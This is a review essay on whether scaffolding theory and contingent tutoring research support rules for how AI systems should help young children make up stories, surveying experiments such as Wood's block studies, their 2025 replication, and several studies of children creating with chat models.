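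Researchers on creativity in early schooling call a similar restraint "standing back". In a 2006 study, the education researcher Teresa Cremin, with Burnard and Craft, used observation, interviews and planning documents to examine how teachers encouraged possibility thinking. Chartered College of Teaching's *Pedagogy and possibility thinking* describes this thinking as moving from asking what an object is and does to asking what one can do with it. The teachers stood back, gave children control and made time and space for their ideas. The study was exploratory, and the researchers say only that these approaches "appeared to foster" such thinking. In advice published by Teach Early Years, Craft adds that standing back requires "acute sensitivity to when and how to respond and lead". The helper therefore still faces the problem of timing that Wood couldn't solve.

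An adult's company may also push children towards a finished product. Arnott and Duncan (2020), in *Grasping the dynamics of creative play*, watched children play with open-ended materials such as blocks, logs and scarves, and with motorised construction kits that came with instructions. In a noisy nursery, children playing together with the open-ended materials moved quickly from one idea to another and rarely built anything they had planned. In a quiet museum room, children using the kits with a parent said what they would build and then built it, sometimes staying for an hour. No adult suggested using a kit for anything other than its intended purpose, though one child turned the Meccano into a doctor's kit and a petrol pump.

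The room, the materials and the people present all changed together, so Arnott and Duncan can't say how much of the difference the parents caused. They regard both kinds of play as creative. A helper who wants children to complete a plan might prefer the museum, while one who wants them to think of new uses for things might prefer the nursery.

### The dragon request at five levels of help

The five levels of help can all produce a reply to "make a story about a dragon".

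| Level | Sample reply | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1: General encouragement | "A dragon story! You start." | That the child will make the story |
| 2: Specific instruction or question | "What does your dragon want?" | Which choice comes first |
| 3: Indicating the material | "Think about its fire. What could happen because of that?" | Where to look for an event |
| 4: Preparing the next action | "Does its fire go out, or does it burn something by accident?" | Two possible events |
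| 5: Doing the next action | "One morning its fire went out. What did the dragon do?" | The event |

The system influences the story from level 2 onwards by choosing what the child should think about. The clearest boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, the child still has to invent the event and could say something nobody else has thought of. At level 4, the system invents two events and the child picks one. The child can refuse both, but only if they notice that refusing is possible. The complete story about Gus goes well beyond level 5.

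Level 3 works differently in a story than with blocks. The blocks are on the table from the start, so a tutor can point to one without adding anything. At the first request for a story, the child has supplied only the word "dragon", so the sample reply has to add fire, which the child's dragon may not have. Ten minutes later, the system could give a level 3 reply that uses only the child's own material, such as "You told me she's scared of boats. Does that matter here?"

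Under Wood's first rule, a child who answers the level 2 question with "I don't know" has failed, and the tutor should immediately give more help. But the child may be thinking, dislike the question, want to hear a story, or be happy with a dragon that doesn't want anything. A chat model has only those three words to go on, whereas a tutor with blocks can watch the child's hands.

Moving up a level is also a greater loss for the child here than with blocks, because the child gives up part of the authorship. One way to adapt the rule would be to try another kind of low-level help first, such as a different question or a reminder of something the child said earlier, and to offer an event only if that fails too. The question would need to be new, since Wood faulted tutors for repeating the old one.

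Waiting can also help. Wood reports that when teachers waited three seconds after a question instead of one, pupils answered more often and at a higher level. In a typed chat, the model can't reply until the child sends something, but it also can't detect that the child has given up. A voice product has to treat some length of silence as the end of the child's turn, so it may interrupt a child who is silent for a long time while inventing a dragon.

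The helper could also make a remark instead of asking a question. In a small study, Wood and Heather Wood found that when teachers offered their own opinions and speculations, children as young as four replied in kind and kept talking. Demanding questions also drew thoughtful answers, but the children made fewer spontaneous comments afterwards. A remark such as "I'd be nervous if a dragon moved in next door" leaves the child free to agree, argue or ignore it, but it also adds a neighbour to the child's story. Because the study was about conversation in general, it doesn't show whether the benefits of such a remark outweigh that intrusion.

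### Wanting to be told a story

All this assumes the child wants to make something, but a child who wants to hear a story has no task to fail at. Wood observes that in lessons and experiments, where the adult sets the purpose, children have to "discover what their intentions are supposed to be". A child who hoped to be told a story and got a question back would have to do the same.

Scaffolding theory gives little reason to withhold a finished story from a child who wants to listen to one. The theory describes how to help someone do something. It doesn't imply that every request should become an occasion for learning, and the pleasure of hearing a story is a good enough reason to tell one.

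Children may also learn things from hearing stories that they don't learn from making them. Grolig (2020) notes that children's books contain words and stories that young children rarely meet elsewhere. Hearing stories also prepares children to make them, if Wood was right that recognising a solution comes before producing one. The children in Paley-style classrooms took ideas from storybooks and television as well as from each other.

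Conversation seems to add to the benefit. In dialogic reading, an adult reads a book aloud and asks questions to get the child talking about it. *Discussing stories* (2011), by Lever and Sénéchal, tested eight weeks of this with small groups of five- and six-year-olds. When they later retold stories from different books, these children included more story elements, especially characters' thoughts and feelings, than children who had practised the sounds of words instead. By contrast, Silva and Cain cite a 2008 study by Sénéchal and colleagues that found no relation between how often families read together and how well children told stories. Reading to children more often may still help in other ways, such as by building their vocabulary. Birescu Iacob (2026), in *Story-Based Communication with Young Children*, reviews reading, oral storytelling and jointly made stories, with particular attention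 to how feedback shapes what children understand.

A system can therefore tell a story and still leave the child something to do. It might finish the story of Gus and then ask why the other dragons laughed at him, or what would have happened if the fire had never come. This resembles dialogic reading more than help with creative work, because the child is thinking about a plot they didn't invent.

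The system could also ask, "Shall I tell you one, or shall we make one up?" This is level 4 help because it offers a choice between two options, but the options concern the activity and leave every decision about the dragon open. The child only has to give one short answer. One weakness is that a child can get into the habit of saying "tell me". Asking the question lets the child choose what they want now. Whether an adult should sometimes encourage the child to want something else is a matter of values, and parents differ on it.

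### Older objections to the metaphor

Several of the difficulties with dragon stories are special cases of complaints that researchers made about scaffolding long before chat models existed. One complaint was that the idea is vague. Stone reports that critics wanted a clearer account of how the child learns from the help, and agrees that the metaphor explains little of this. The word can also be applied to almost anything. Arnott and Duncan, for example, use it for the freedom and variety of the nursery, where no particular person is adjusting any particular help. Stone would keep the metaphor anyway, because it draws attention to guidance that is temporary and connects new work to a long line of research, but wants a fuller theory of how adult and child come to understand each other. Wood's rule removes the vagueness for the blocks, but not for a story when nobody has specified what counts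 as success.

Other critics objected that scaffolding makes the child passive. Searle warned in 1984 that an insensitive teacher could use it to justify "the imposition of a structure on the student". Barbara Rogoff and colleagues stressed in the same year that children actively arrange the help they get. Wood replies with a thought experiment in which a perfectly contingent tutor works with two children, one of whom finds the task much harder. An observer who watched only the tutor could tell which child was struggling, because each of the tutor's moves depends on what the child has just done.

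The reply shows that the child can control how much help they get, but not that they have any say in the goal. Both of Wood's imaginary children are working on the tutor's task. Langer and Applebee, who applied scaffolding to reading and writing, dealt with this more directly in 1986 by including the student's ownership of the activity among their five components of good instructional scaffolding. Under their version, a system that steered every child towards Gus's story would fail on ownership, even if it adjusted its hints perfectly.

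Rogoff and others also argued that the metaphor reflects middle-class life in industrial societies, where one adult often sits down to teach one child. In some societies children learn much more from other children, and Rogoff preferred to speak of apprenticeship, where the learner joins an activity the community already values. There is some evidence that adjusted help also occurs outside industrial societies. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield studied mothers in rural southern Mexico teaching their daughters to weave. As the girls gained experience, the mothers relied less on combining words with demonstrations and more on words alone. They also gave fewer direct commands as each session went on.

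The mothers in Greenfield's study knew how to weave the cloth, so the study supports adjusting help more than any particular idea of a good result. Ideas of a good story may vary more than weaving techniques do. A scheme that scores stories on whether they include a problem, feelings and a prediction describes one kind of story, and a child brought up on another kind could receive more and more help with something they were already doing well.

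The criticism most relevant to creative work comes from the psychologist Yrjö Engeström, who argued that scaffolding "is restricted to the acquisition of the given", meaning that the child acquires knowledge the adult already has. Stone answers that the link with Vygotsky lets scaffolding cover changes in how a child understands something, as well as new skills. A defender can also separate the form of a story from its content. Adults already have the habit of asking why a character did something, and they can pass it on. When a child then asks why a dragon is scared of boats, the adult won't know the answer until the child invents it.

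## Experiments on adjusting help to the child

Scaffolding theory is most likely to hold for building a block pyramid, because everyone agrees on what the finished pyramid looks like. If adjusting help to the child makes no difference there, there is little support for doing it in storytelling. For 47 years, the main experimental evidence that adjusting help made a difference in block building came from 32 children.

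### Four ways to teach the pyramid

Wood's research on mothers couldn't show whether following his two rules caused children to learn more. To find that out, an experimenter has to choose the teaching method for each child. David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton did this in 1978. They trained a tutor in four teaching methods, and the tutor taught eight children with each. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples.

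| Condition | How the tutor teaches | When the child can't join two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shows the child what to do | Joins them while the child watches |
| Verbal | Uses words only | "Put the peg in the hole" |
| Swing | Switches between vague encouragement and demonstration | Goes from "you have a go" straight to joining them |
| Contingent | Moves up the five-level scale after a failure and down after a success | Having pointed to the blocks, now turns one so that the peg faces the hole |

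The swing condition is similar to contingent teaching. A tutor who switches to a demonstration when the child fails, and back to encouragement when the child succeeds, also gives more help after failure and less after success, but she skips the levels in between. If the tutor timed her switches this way, comparing swing with contingent teaching tests whether the intermediate levels of help matter, and provides little evidence about whether to adjust help at all.

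After the lesson, the researchers tested what each child could do without help. The contingent group did far better than each of the other three groups. The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, puts the advantage at between d = 3.25 and d = 5.69. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, then at d = 3.25 the average child in the contingent group would outscore more than 99.9% of the other group.

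Eight children per group leave a lot of doubt about the size of such a difference. For two groups of n children each, the usual approximation for the standard error of d is:

SE = √(2/n + d²/4n)

With n = 8 and d = 3.25, the standard error is √(0.25 + 0.33), or about 0.76. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.8 to 4.7.

Even the bottom of that range is an enormous effect. If the teaching method made no difference, two random groups of eight would differ by at least 3.25 standard deviations less than once in ten thousand experiments, so luck in who joined which group is a poor explanation on its own. But the formula accounts only for that kind of luck, not for a tutor who teaches more warmly when using the method she believes in, or for journals that prefer striking results. Because of that preference, published small studies tend to exaggerate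 their effects, which researchers call the winner's curse.

### The same experiment with 285 children

In his 2002 keynote, Wood counted about 20 studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring and thought they gave the theory pretty good support. Few of them resembled the 1978 experiment. A project description on a staff page, Utrecht University's *Dr. Nienke Smit*, lists only two studies that tested the same idea in a similar way. Nobody had repeated the block experiment itself. The two similar studies involved older children, mathematics or science problems and different comparison methods. Both favoured adjusted help, but their estimates were again very imprecise.

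Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four conditions, using the same puzzle and instructions. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. Hendrick adds that several trained tutors taught the children at 26 locations in 2021 and 2022, and that the people who scored the children's performance didn't know which condition each child was in.

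The children who received contingent teaching did no better than the others on any of the study's three measures (outcome, efficiency and autonomy) when they later worked alone. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 71 children, and the formula above gives an interval of about 0.33 on either side of zero. The experiment would very probably have detected an effect a third the size of the original one, but it could have missed a real benefit of 0.2.

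Failing to find a difference is not in itself evidence that there is none, since a weak experiment can miss a real one. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses, here that the teaching method makes no difference and that it makes some. A factor of 10 in favour of no difference means that the results were ten times as probable under that hypothesis. If a teacher starts with odds of nine to one that contingent teaching works better, a factor of 10 against it should lower her odds to nine to ten, slightly worse than even.

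Hendrick describes the replication's Bayes factors as strong evidence for no difference, which by a common convention means a factor of at least 10. The factor also depends on how large a gain the rival hypothesis predicts. Similar results across the groups are therefore strong evidence against the large effect described in textbooks, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

The tutors' mistakes might explain the replication's result. Smit and colleagues report that their tutors followed the prescribed teaching 68.9% of the time, similar to the 70% reported for the original experiment. But in 1986 Wood put the original tutor's rate at about 85%. The two figures for the original may count different things, such as one condition rather than all four. If 85% is the right comparison, the new tutors applied the rule noticeably less well. Either way, the replication tested the rule as applied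 by trained people, who got roughly three in ten moves wrong.

### Why the results might differ

Hendrick reports that the demonstration, verbal and swing groups performed almost identically in the two experiments, and only the contingent groups differed. The eight children in the original contingent group attempted the task far more often than children in the replication, and Hendrick suggests that they may have been more motivated or confident from the start.

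That may be part of the answer, but the original effect seems too large for chance alone to have put eight such children together. Something in the lessons may have made them more active. The tutor may have been more enthusiastic when teaching by the rules, or had a skill that the written procedure left out. If it was skill, contingent teaching can work very well, but nobody has yet managed to write down how to do it.

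Smit's own hypothesis concerns attention. She told Hendrick that the pilot work with the puzzle also included four-year-olds, and that older three-year-olds did much better in it than younger ones. The children's language varied widely, and many lost attention. Contingent teaching may need a child who can stay with an adult on the same goal for several minutes. It also relies partly on speech, which had worked poorly with the three-year-olds in the 1976 study. If so, the rule might still help children of five or six, but no comparable experiment has tested it at those ages.

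Smit wrote to Wood about the results, and Wood replied that the "ecology of infants" had changed a lot, though he still thought, as Smit did, that preschoolers should be able to learn the task. Hendrick objects that this kind of reply can protect a belief from any evidence unless someone specifies what has changed. The close match in the other three conditions is also a problem for Wood, because whatever changed in children's lives would have to have eliminated a huge effect of one teaching method while barely changing performance under the other three. That could have happened if contingent teaching demands more of a child than watching or listening does, but this explanation needs its own evidence.

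Timing is another possible explanation. The rule requires an immediate response to failure, but some children in the replication were shy and slow to begin, while others made one quick attempt after another. A tutor has to decide whether not starting counts as a failure. If it does, she has to interrupt a child who may only be thinking. Some children asked for more help as soon as they had received some, because they wanted to finish the pyramid and the tutor's aim was to make them independent.

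Hendrick also questions the scale. It ranks a gentle gesture towards a block as more help than spoken instructions, but a tutor who dictates every move in words may control the child more. If the ranking is wrong, some moves that count as reducing help actually increase the tutor's control.

### What the null result rules out

In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says the study shows only that scaffolding "doesn't work as well as was believed," not that it fails altogether. All four groups received teaching, so the experiment can't show whether help is better than no help. It also doesn't test fading, because each child had only one lesson.

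The replication removes the best experimental support for the claim that children learn more when a tutor follows Wood's rule. Children who watched demonstrations also did as well on their own as those who received carefully graded help, which counts against the assumption that showing a child what to do leaves the child less able to do it.

That finding doesn't transfer directly to finished stories. A child who copies what the tutor did with the pyramid has succeeded, but a child may repeat the story of Gus perfectly without having practised inventing anything. To learn whether a demonstration helps with invention, an experimenter would have to ask the child for a different story afterwards and judge how much of it was new.

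### Teachers and small groups

Dutch researchers tested contingent help in ordinary classrooms, with 30 social studies teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15. The students worked in groups of about four on a five-lesson project about the European Union, with open-ended assignments that included a brochure on what the EU means for young people's lives. Seventeen of the teachers took a course in contingent teaching, with a two-hour session on theory and three sessions reviewing video of their own lessons.

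The researchers measured contingency in sequences of three turns, in which the teacher spoke, a student replied and the teacher spoke again. A sequence counted as contingent if the teacher took more control after a reply that showed poor understanding, or less after one that showed good understanding. The share of contingent sequences rose from about 50% to about 80% among the teachers on the course and stayed between 30% and 40% among the others. Teachers can evidently learn to adjust their help to a student's understanding.

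The course also had the unplanned effect of increasing the time groups worked alone between the teacher's visits from five minutes to about ten, probably because it takes longer to find out what a group understands before helping it. Because the training had changed both contingency and time working alone, the researchers examined how the two were related to students' results across all the classes, instead of comparing trained with untrained teachers. This provides weaker evidence about cause.

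Students with more contingent teachers didn't gain more on either knowledge test. After the researchers adjusted for how hard students said they had worked, more contingent help was associated with larger gains on the multiple-choice test when the teacher came rarely, but with smaller gains when the teacher came often. This pattern is fragile because it was absent from the other test and because the help may itself affect how hard students work, in which case adjusting for effort can mislead. Students appreciated contingent help more, but contingency explained only about 4% of the differences in appreciation.

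A chat model is available at any moment, so it is more like the teacher who came often than the one who came rarely. If the pattern is real, contingent help had no advantage when the teacher came often. The tests also measured knowledge of the EU, not the quality of the brochures, so they can't show whether contingent help improved the most creative part of the work.

### Whether fading improves learning

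Most of the experimental evidence on fading comes from software for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Some programs reduce their support on a fixed schedule, some adjust it to the student's performance, and others never change it.

*Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) combined 333 results from 144 experiments, with learners from primary school to adulthood. Computer-based support raised learning by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, which would put the average supported student ahead of about 68% of the comparison group. Programs that never changed their support did about as well as programs that faded it or added to it. Among programs that changed it, the basis for the change made no difference.

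Smaller analyses had suggested otherwise. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found that programs without fading had larger effects than programs with fixed fading. Differences in fading accounted for 30% of the variation in results, and the researchers aimed to steer designers away from fixed schedules. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues), which covered 35 studies, found that changing support according to performance worked better than fixed fading. Neither pattern appeared in the analysis of 144 experiments, which deserves more weight because it is much larger.

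Even the large analysis compares different programs in different experiments. A designer may add fading to a program for a harder subject, or for students who have longer to learn, and such differences could hide a benefit of fading. Students who keep the software's support during the test also can't show whether they can work without it. A better experiment would randomly assign students to use the same program with or without fading, then test everyone without the support. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of an AI writing coach, didn't vary the rate of fading.

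None of the three analyses found that fading support works better than keeping it constant. They also concern problem-solving in technical subjects, with the largest effects among adults, so they are only indirect evidence about a six-year-old's stories.

### When the child has to ask

Weaker children were reluctant to ask QUADRATIC, Wood's algebra program, for help. Earlier studies had found the same reluctance with human teachers. According to Wood's summary of those studies, children who know less tend to ask for help less when they are in trouble, and are less able to use the help they get. To ask for help, a child has to notice that something has gone wrong, which takes some knowledge of what a right answer would look like.

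Once Wood allowed for what learners already knew, those who asked for help instead of risking another error learned more, and the effect was significant among the lower achievers, who asked least. This suggests that the children weren't using hints to avoid thinking, since hints should then have been linked to less learning or made no difference. Children also waited longer before asking for help than before making either a right or a wrong move, which Wood took as a sign that they were thinking first.

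A later program, DATA, led Wood to change his mind about the weaker learners. It taught basic arithmetic, assessed each child in detail and began with the simplest problems the child found difficult. With DATA, low scorers were as likely as high scorers to ask for help and to correct their own mistakes. Wood concluded that researchers, including himself, had been too quick to see poor help-seeking as a weakness in the child. Most experiments, like QUADRATIC, set everyone the same problems, and a child who is thoroughly lost may have no idea what to ask. The two programs taught different subjects, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of this explanation.

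Like QUADRATIC, an ordinary chat model helps only when asked. But QUADRATIC recorded every attempt and gave the child feedback on whether it was right, whereas a chat model can't distinguish a child who has abandoned three dragon stories on paper from one who has just thought of the word "dragon".

QUADRATIC also let the child choose only when to get help. A child who types "make a story about a dragon" chooses the amount of help too, by asking for the whole story. Wood's evidence that children didn't misuse hints therefore doesn't show that they won't misuse a system that produces a complete product on demand.

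DATA suggests that making the task smaller can help a child who can't ask for the right thing. A child who doesn't know how to begin a story may be able to name the dragon. But DATA tested each child first, while the model would have to guess that the child needed a smaller task.

### Contingent help and fading as grounds for a rule

According to Utrecht University, the Dutch education inspectorate considers adaptive instruction, meaning teaching that fits the student's understanding, an important standard and evaluates every year how far teachers provide it. The inspectorate adopted that position before the best-known experiment failed to replicate, whereas anyone writing a similar standard for AI systems now would be doing so after that failure.

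A rule-maker can assume that people can learn to give contingent help, that older students like it slightly more and that it did the three-year-olds no measurable harm. These findings are enough to support recommending it to designers, who can drop it if children don't respond well. Scoring a chat model on how often its replies follow Wood's rule would need stronger evidence, because a model could get full marks without any child learning more. Software might follow the rule far more consistently than the tutors did, at least where it can recognise a failure. It is not known whether that would help children learn more, but an experiment could test it.

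If adults want a child to be able to invent stories alone, the help has to stop at some point, but the evidence doesn't show that fading it gradually works better than stopping at once. A rule that made an app give less help each week would impose a fixed schedule, which did worst in the smaller analyses and no better than constant support in the largest. A rule that required a company to show what children can do without its system, and let the company decide when and how to withdraw help, would be easier to defend.

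## Studies of children creating with AI

Most researchers studying children's creative work with AI have judged the stories made during the session. Only a few have asked the children to invent something alone afterwards, so a company that had to show what children can do without its product would have few studies to copy. In one experiment that did include such a test, children became more creative after hearing finished answers from an AI, which counts against banning finished output outright.

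### Hearing an AI's ideas

In *Preliminary insights into the effects of ChatGPT on children's creativity*, Armitage, Crimston and Redshaw (2024) gave 140 children aged six to eleven the Alternative Uses Test. The test asks for unusual uses for a common object, such as trousers as a makeshift flag. Psychologists use it to measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

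The children took the test before and after one of three activities. One group heard single-word uses that ChatGPT had generated for three objects, another heard the uses as whole sentences, and the third drew a picture containing the three objects. The children's own ideas on the test were for different objects, and the people who scored them didn't know which activity each child had done. Scores rose by an average of 0.55 in the two AI groups and 0.04 in the drawing group. Based on the standard errors, the true difference between these gains could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so hearing the ideas probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

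The test used different objects, so the children couldn't just repeat what they had heard. The equivalent for the six-year-old with the dragon would be to hear a finished story about a robot and then make up a dragon story. The story of Gus instead answers the child's own request, which leaves the child no story to make unless someone asks for another.

Wood's condition that a learner must recognise a solution before producing one may explain the gain. A child who has never played this game doesn't know whether silly answers count, and a few examples make that clear. If so, examples from a teacher or a book might work equally well. The experiment didn't test this, since the drawing group heard no examples. The published account, a one-page conference abstract, reports no later test, so the gain may not have lasted beyond the session.

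### Early studies of chat models as partners

In *Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent* (Chin, Lee and colleagues, 2024), eight children aged five and six made up stories with a parent and with ChatGPT. The exchanges with parents were shorter and more frequent. ChatGPT praised the children more often, and more of them picked the ChatGPT session as their favourite. According to a later summary in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the parents asked more about characters and settings, while ChatGPT's structured replies left less room for back-and-forth.

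Eight families are too few to show how chat models and parents differ in general, and the model behind ChatGPT has changed several times since. In a larger experiment in 2025, Xuechen Liu and colleagues studied 73 children aged four to eight who made up stories with either an AI or a human partner. Fan and colleagues report that the children with an AI partner gave more brief answers and fewer detailed ones. About half of their detailed answers only listed actions in order, whereas children with a human partner also filled in the background and explained why things happened.

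That difference may come more from the questions the partner asks than from the partner being a machine. Children probably give fewer reasons when their partner never asks why something happened, and a designer can instruct a chat model to ask.

Another early project dealt with creative self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can create things. In *I want it to talk like Darth Vader*, Newman, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite research suggesting that this belief weakens as children move up through school. Between February and May 2023, they ran six design workshops in which 12 children aged 7 to 13 tried AI tools for text, pictures and music. They used the workshops to build a model of the circumstances that shape how children create with AI. They argued that children may not connect what they typed with what the system produced unless someone helps them see the link. A child who doesn't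 see it has little reason to feel proud of the result. Five to eight adults worked alongside the children in every session, so the workshops can't show how a child alone with a chatbot would feel.

Later experiments measured confidence and enjoyment directly, but in adults. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* reports an experiment with 225 university students. Those who used ChatGPT did better at a creative writing task but had a worse experience of it. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) found that adults rated their own creativity lower after a set of word puzzles than before. The drop was more than twice as large for people who had received hints from an AI as for people who had worked alone. If children react the same way, a system that gives hints to protect their confidence could lower it.

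### Which questions children answer

In *Tinker Tales*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a storytelling game and tried it in the homes of ten American children aged six to eight. The child puts toy characters on a board and, at each of four stages, picks tokens for a place, an object and a feeling. The AI turns these choices into a short passage and reads it aloud. It then asks the child about the passage and rewrites it to include the answers.

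In one session, a child picked a cave, a lantern and the feeling "scared". The AI invented a loud noise and a huge dragon asleep behind some rocks, then asked what else the characters might do when they saw it. The child said that Rabbit would scream and wake the dragon, and the AI added the scream to the story. The AI invented the next event before asking the child for anything, which on Wood's scale is level 5 help followed by a level 2 question.

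Children played one session with questions about specific parts of the story and another with a general invitation to add something.

| Question about | Example | Answers that added to the story |
|---|---|---|
| Further events | "What else do you think they might do at the river?" | 90% |
| Causes | "Why do you think they decided to follow the Map?" | 100% |
| Feelings | "How do they feel about each other right now?" | 62% |
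| Anything | "Would you like to add something to the story?" | 37% |

Most refusals were short. Children turned down the general invitation with replies such as "I'm good" and "The story is perfect." Every answer about causes gave a reason, and a third also added a new event.

The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. A child can answer the general invitation with "no", but "no" makes no sense as an answer to why the characters followed the map. A child who thinks the story is perfect hasn't failed at anything. The question about feelings was also specific, yet children often refused it. In the dragon example it came straight after another question, so some children may have been tired of questions.

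The percentages also come from very few answers. Each child heard two questions about events and two about causes, so each of the top two percentages is based on no more than 20 answers. Children responded to the general invitation in widely different ways, and one added "magical people, fairies and magical trees". A child who already has ideas may use their turn to answer a specific question when they would otherwise have offered an idea of their own.

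Designers can use the finding that a specific question is more likely to get a reply than general encouragement. Choi and colleagues didn't examine whether children who answer such questions later tell better stories on their own. They recorded no sound or video, to protect the families' privacy, so readers of the transcripts can't tell a bored "no" from a contented one.

### Pointing at what a child left out

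In *Tellimation*, Cavez, Olszewski and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs a child's attention without supplying new words. The child looks at a picture and says what is happening. The software compares the description with the picture and animates something the child missed or got wrong. For example, when a child says a dog is sitting and smiling, the scene goes dark around the old man whose lap the dog is on. This is level 3 help because the system indicates the material and the child finds the words.

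Tellimation also combines contingent help with fading, adjusting the strength of its cues in a way that resembles Wood's rule. If a child repeats a mistake, the next cue for it is stronger. Each time the child gets that part of the story right, the cue weakens, and it can end up fainter than it started. If the child ignores a suggestion to add something, the cue strengthens by only half as much, because leaving a detail out may be the child's choice.

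Twelve children aged 7 to 11 tried the software. Seven had a diagnosed speech or language difficulty, and the parents of the other five reported one. Each child was due to tell two stories with animations and two without, but one stopped after the animated pair. In the stories without animations, the software still checked for gaps but showed the child nothing. Children addressed 46% of the gaps when they saw animations (197 of 425) and 13% when they didn't (34 of 265). Ten of the eleven children who told both kinds of story addressed a larger share with the animations.

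The stories with animations were hardly more complete, averaging 12.9 of 15 story elements on a checklist, compared with 12.2 without animations. In the animated stories, the software also found a gap after everything the children said, so it never treated a description as good enough.

As in the experiments on adults' questions, the picture supplies the story, so the software can check what the child says against it. In one scene, a boy in a park is getting a new balloon from a seller. A child said the boy was getting closer to his home. The software flagged this as wrong, and the child changed it to say the boy was excited about his balloon. This corrected a mistake in describing the picture, but the same prompt would have removed a plot idea if the child had been inventing a story. A version for invented stories could point only to things the child had already said.

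### The same help for strong and weak storytellers

Fan and colleagues asked which children benefit when everyone gets the same kind of support. Forty children aged 7 to 12 at a Chinese primary school made one story with an AI system and another on a paper storyboard. With the AI, the child chose a character, three scenes and the emotions for each, then composed six paragraphs. For each paragraph, the system offered eight words, four that fitted the story closely and four that were more surprising, and the child built the paragraph around one of them. If a princess was reading in a garden, "crown" might be a close word and "moonlight" a surprising one. The system also illustrated each paragraph, but the child composed all the sentences.

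Five experts scored the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity, richness, coherence and structure without knowing which method the children had used. Of the 38 children who finished both stories, 27 did better with the AI and 11 did worse. Children in the lowest-scoring third on paper gained an average of 0.81 points with the AI, improving most in creativity and richness. Those in the highest-scoring third lost an average of 0.29 points, mainly in coherence and structure.

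Individual cases suggest several reasons. One boy had few ideas of his own and accepted every word the system gave him. His score rose from 1.35 on paper to 3.00 with the system. The best storyteller on paper fell from 4.65 to 3.30 and asked in frustration, "Can I type my own keywords?!" Under Wood's second rule, she would have received less help once she was doing well, but the system had no setting for that. Another strong storyteller asked for new pictures 30 times, 22 of them for the last paragraph, and seems to have neglected the story.

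A fourth child's stories show that the comparison also reflects the effort of drawing, not only ideas. On paper, she put a lot of effort into the drawings and then wrote 81 Chinese characters. With the AI illustrating, she produced 476. Not having to draw may have helped her more than any of the suggested words did.

Some of the overall pattern would appear even if the system had no effect. A child who lands in the lowest third because of a bad day with the paper storyboard will probably do better at any second attempt, and a child who had an unusually good day will probably do worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, also inflates the paper's most striking figure, an 83.5% narrowing of the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the group.

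Fan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by using some experts' scores to measure the children's starting level and other experts' scores to measure their gains. Weaker children still gained more. That rules out one expert's harsh or generous marking as the cause, but not a child's bad day, which would have lowered every expert's scores. The spread of the scores is better evidence, because the variance for the AI stories was less than half that for the paper stories. Regression to the mean changes which children are near the top and bottom without bringing the whole group closer together, so the system probably did even out the quality of the stories.

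Doshi and Hauser found something similar with about 300 adults in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). Readers rated short stories as more creative when the writer had received ideas from an AI, especially if the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more alike. The more creative writers' stories improved little but didn't get worse, perhaps because these adults could ignore the AI's ideas, whereas the children had to build each paragraph around a word from the system.

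### Hints that never become answers

Help can also fail by staying at too low a level. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 157 pupils aged 13 and 14 use a writing assistant called WriteAid in English classes at a South Korean middle school over six weeks. The teacher wanted pupils to try things for themselves, so the researchers told the model to guide them step by step without giving direct answers. For each reply, the model chose one of six teaching strategies from van de Pol and colleagues, such as giving a hint, explaining or asking a question.

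When one pupil asked for the English word for "peak", the model gave a hint, which was odd because pupils can rarely work out a foreign word they have never met. Weaker pupils often answered "I don't know" several times in a row, and the model kept guiding them. Myung and colleagues counted signs of annoyance or confusion in the messages of 15 pupils, such as "Give me the right answer!!" They found 3.8 per writing session among the strongest pupils, 12.2 in the middle group and 11.4 among the weakest.

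WriteAid's instructions barred it from doing the next step for the pupil, which is the top level of help on Wood's scale, so a pupil who kept failing kept getting hints. The study is therefore evidence against withholding answers indefinitely, but weaker evidence about help that becomes more direct when a learner is stuck. A limit on creative systems would need to allow more direct help for a child who has tried to answer several questions and still can't think of anything.

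Two to three weeks after the lessons, the pupils wrote an essay on the same topic without AI or help from the teacher. The strongest group correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had made with WriteAid, the middle group 37.8% and the weakest group 14.0%. The researchers sorted pupils into these groups by their marks on that same essay, and a pupil who remembered correct sentences was more likely to get a high mark, so the figures don't show that the help worked only for strong pupils. No class worked without WriteAid or with a version that gave answers, so the study also can't show whether another kind of help would have left pupils remembering more.

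The teacher noticed that pupils who had rarely asked questions in class now asked even fewer, because they could ask WriteAid instead. This may have suited shy pupils, but it also made it harder for the teacher to notice what many pupils found difficult and explain it to the whole class.

### Finished answers compared with hints

To test whether finished stories leave children less able to invent their own, researchers would have to randomly assign children to receive either finished work or hints, then ask all of them to create something alone. No such experiment with children has been found.

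The best-known experiment with this design is about mathematics. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 839 Turkish high school students to practise with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that withheld direct answers, or without AI. All of them then sat an exam without help, as *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) explains in a survey of such trials. Students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI, but the version that withheld answers largely avoided this harm.

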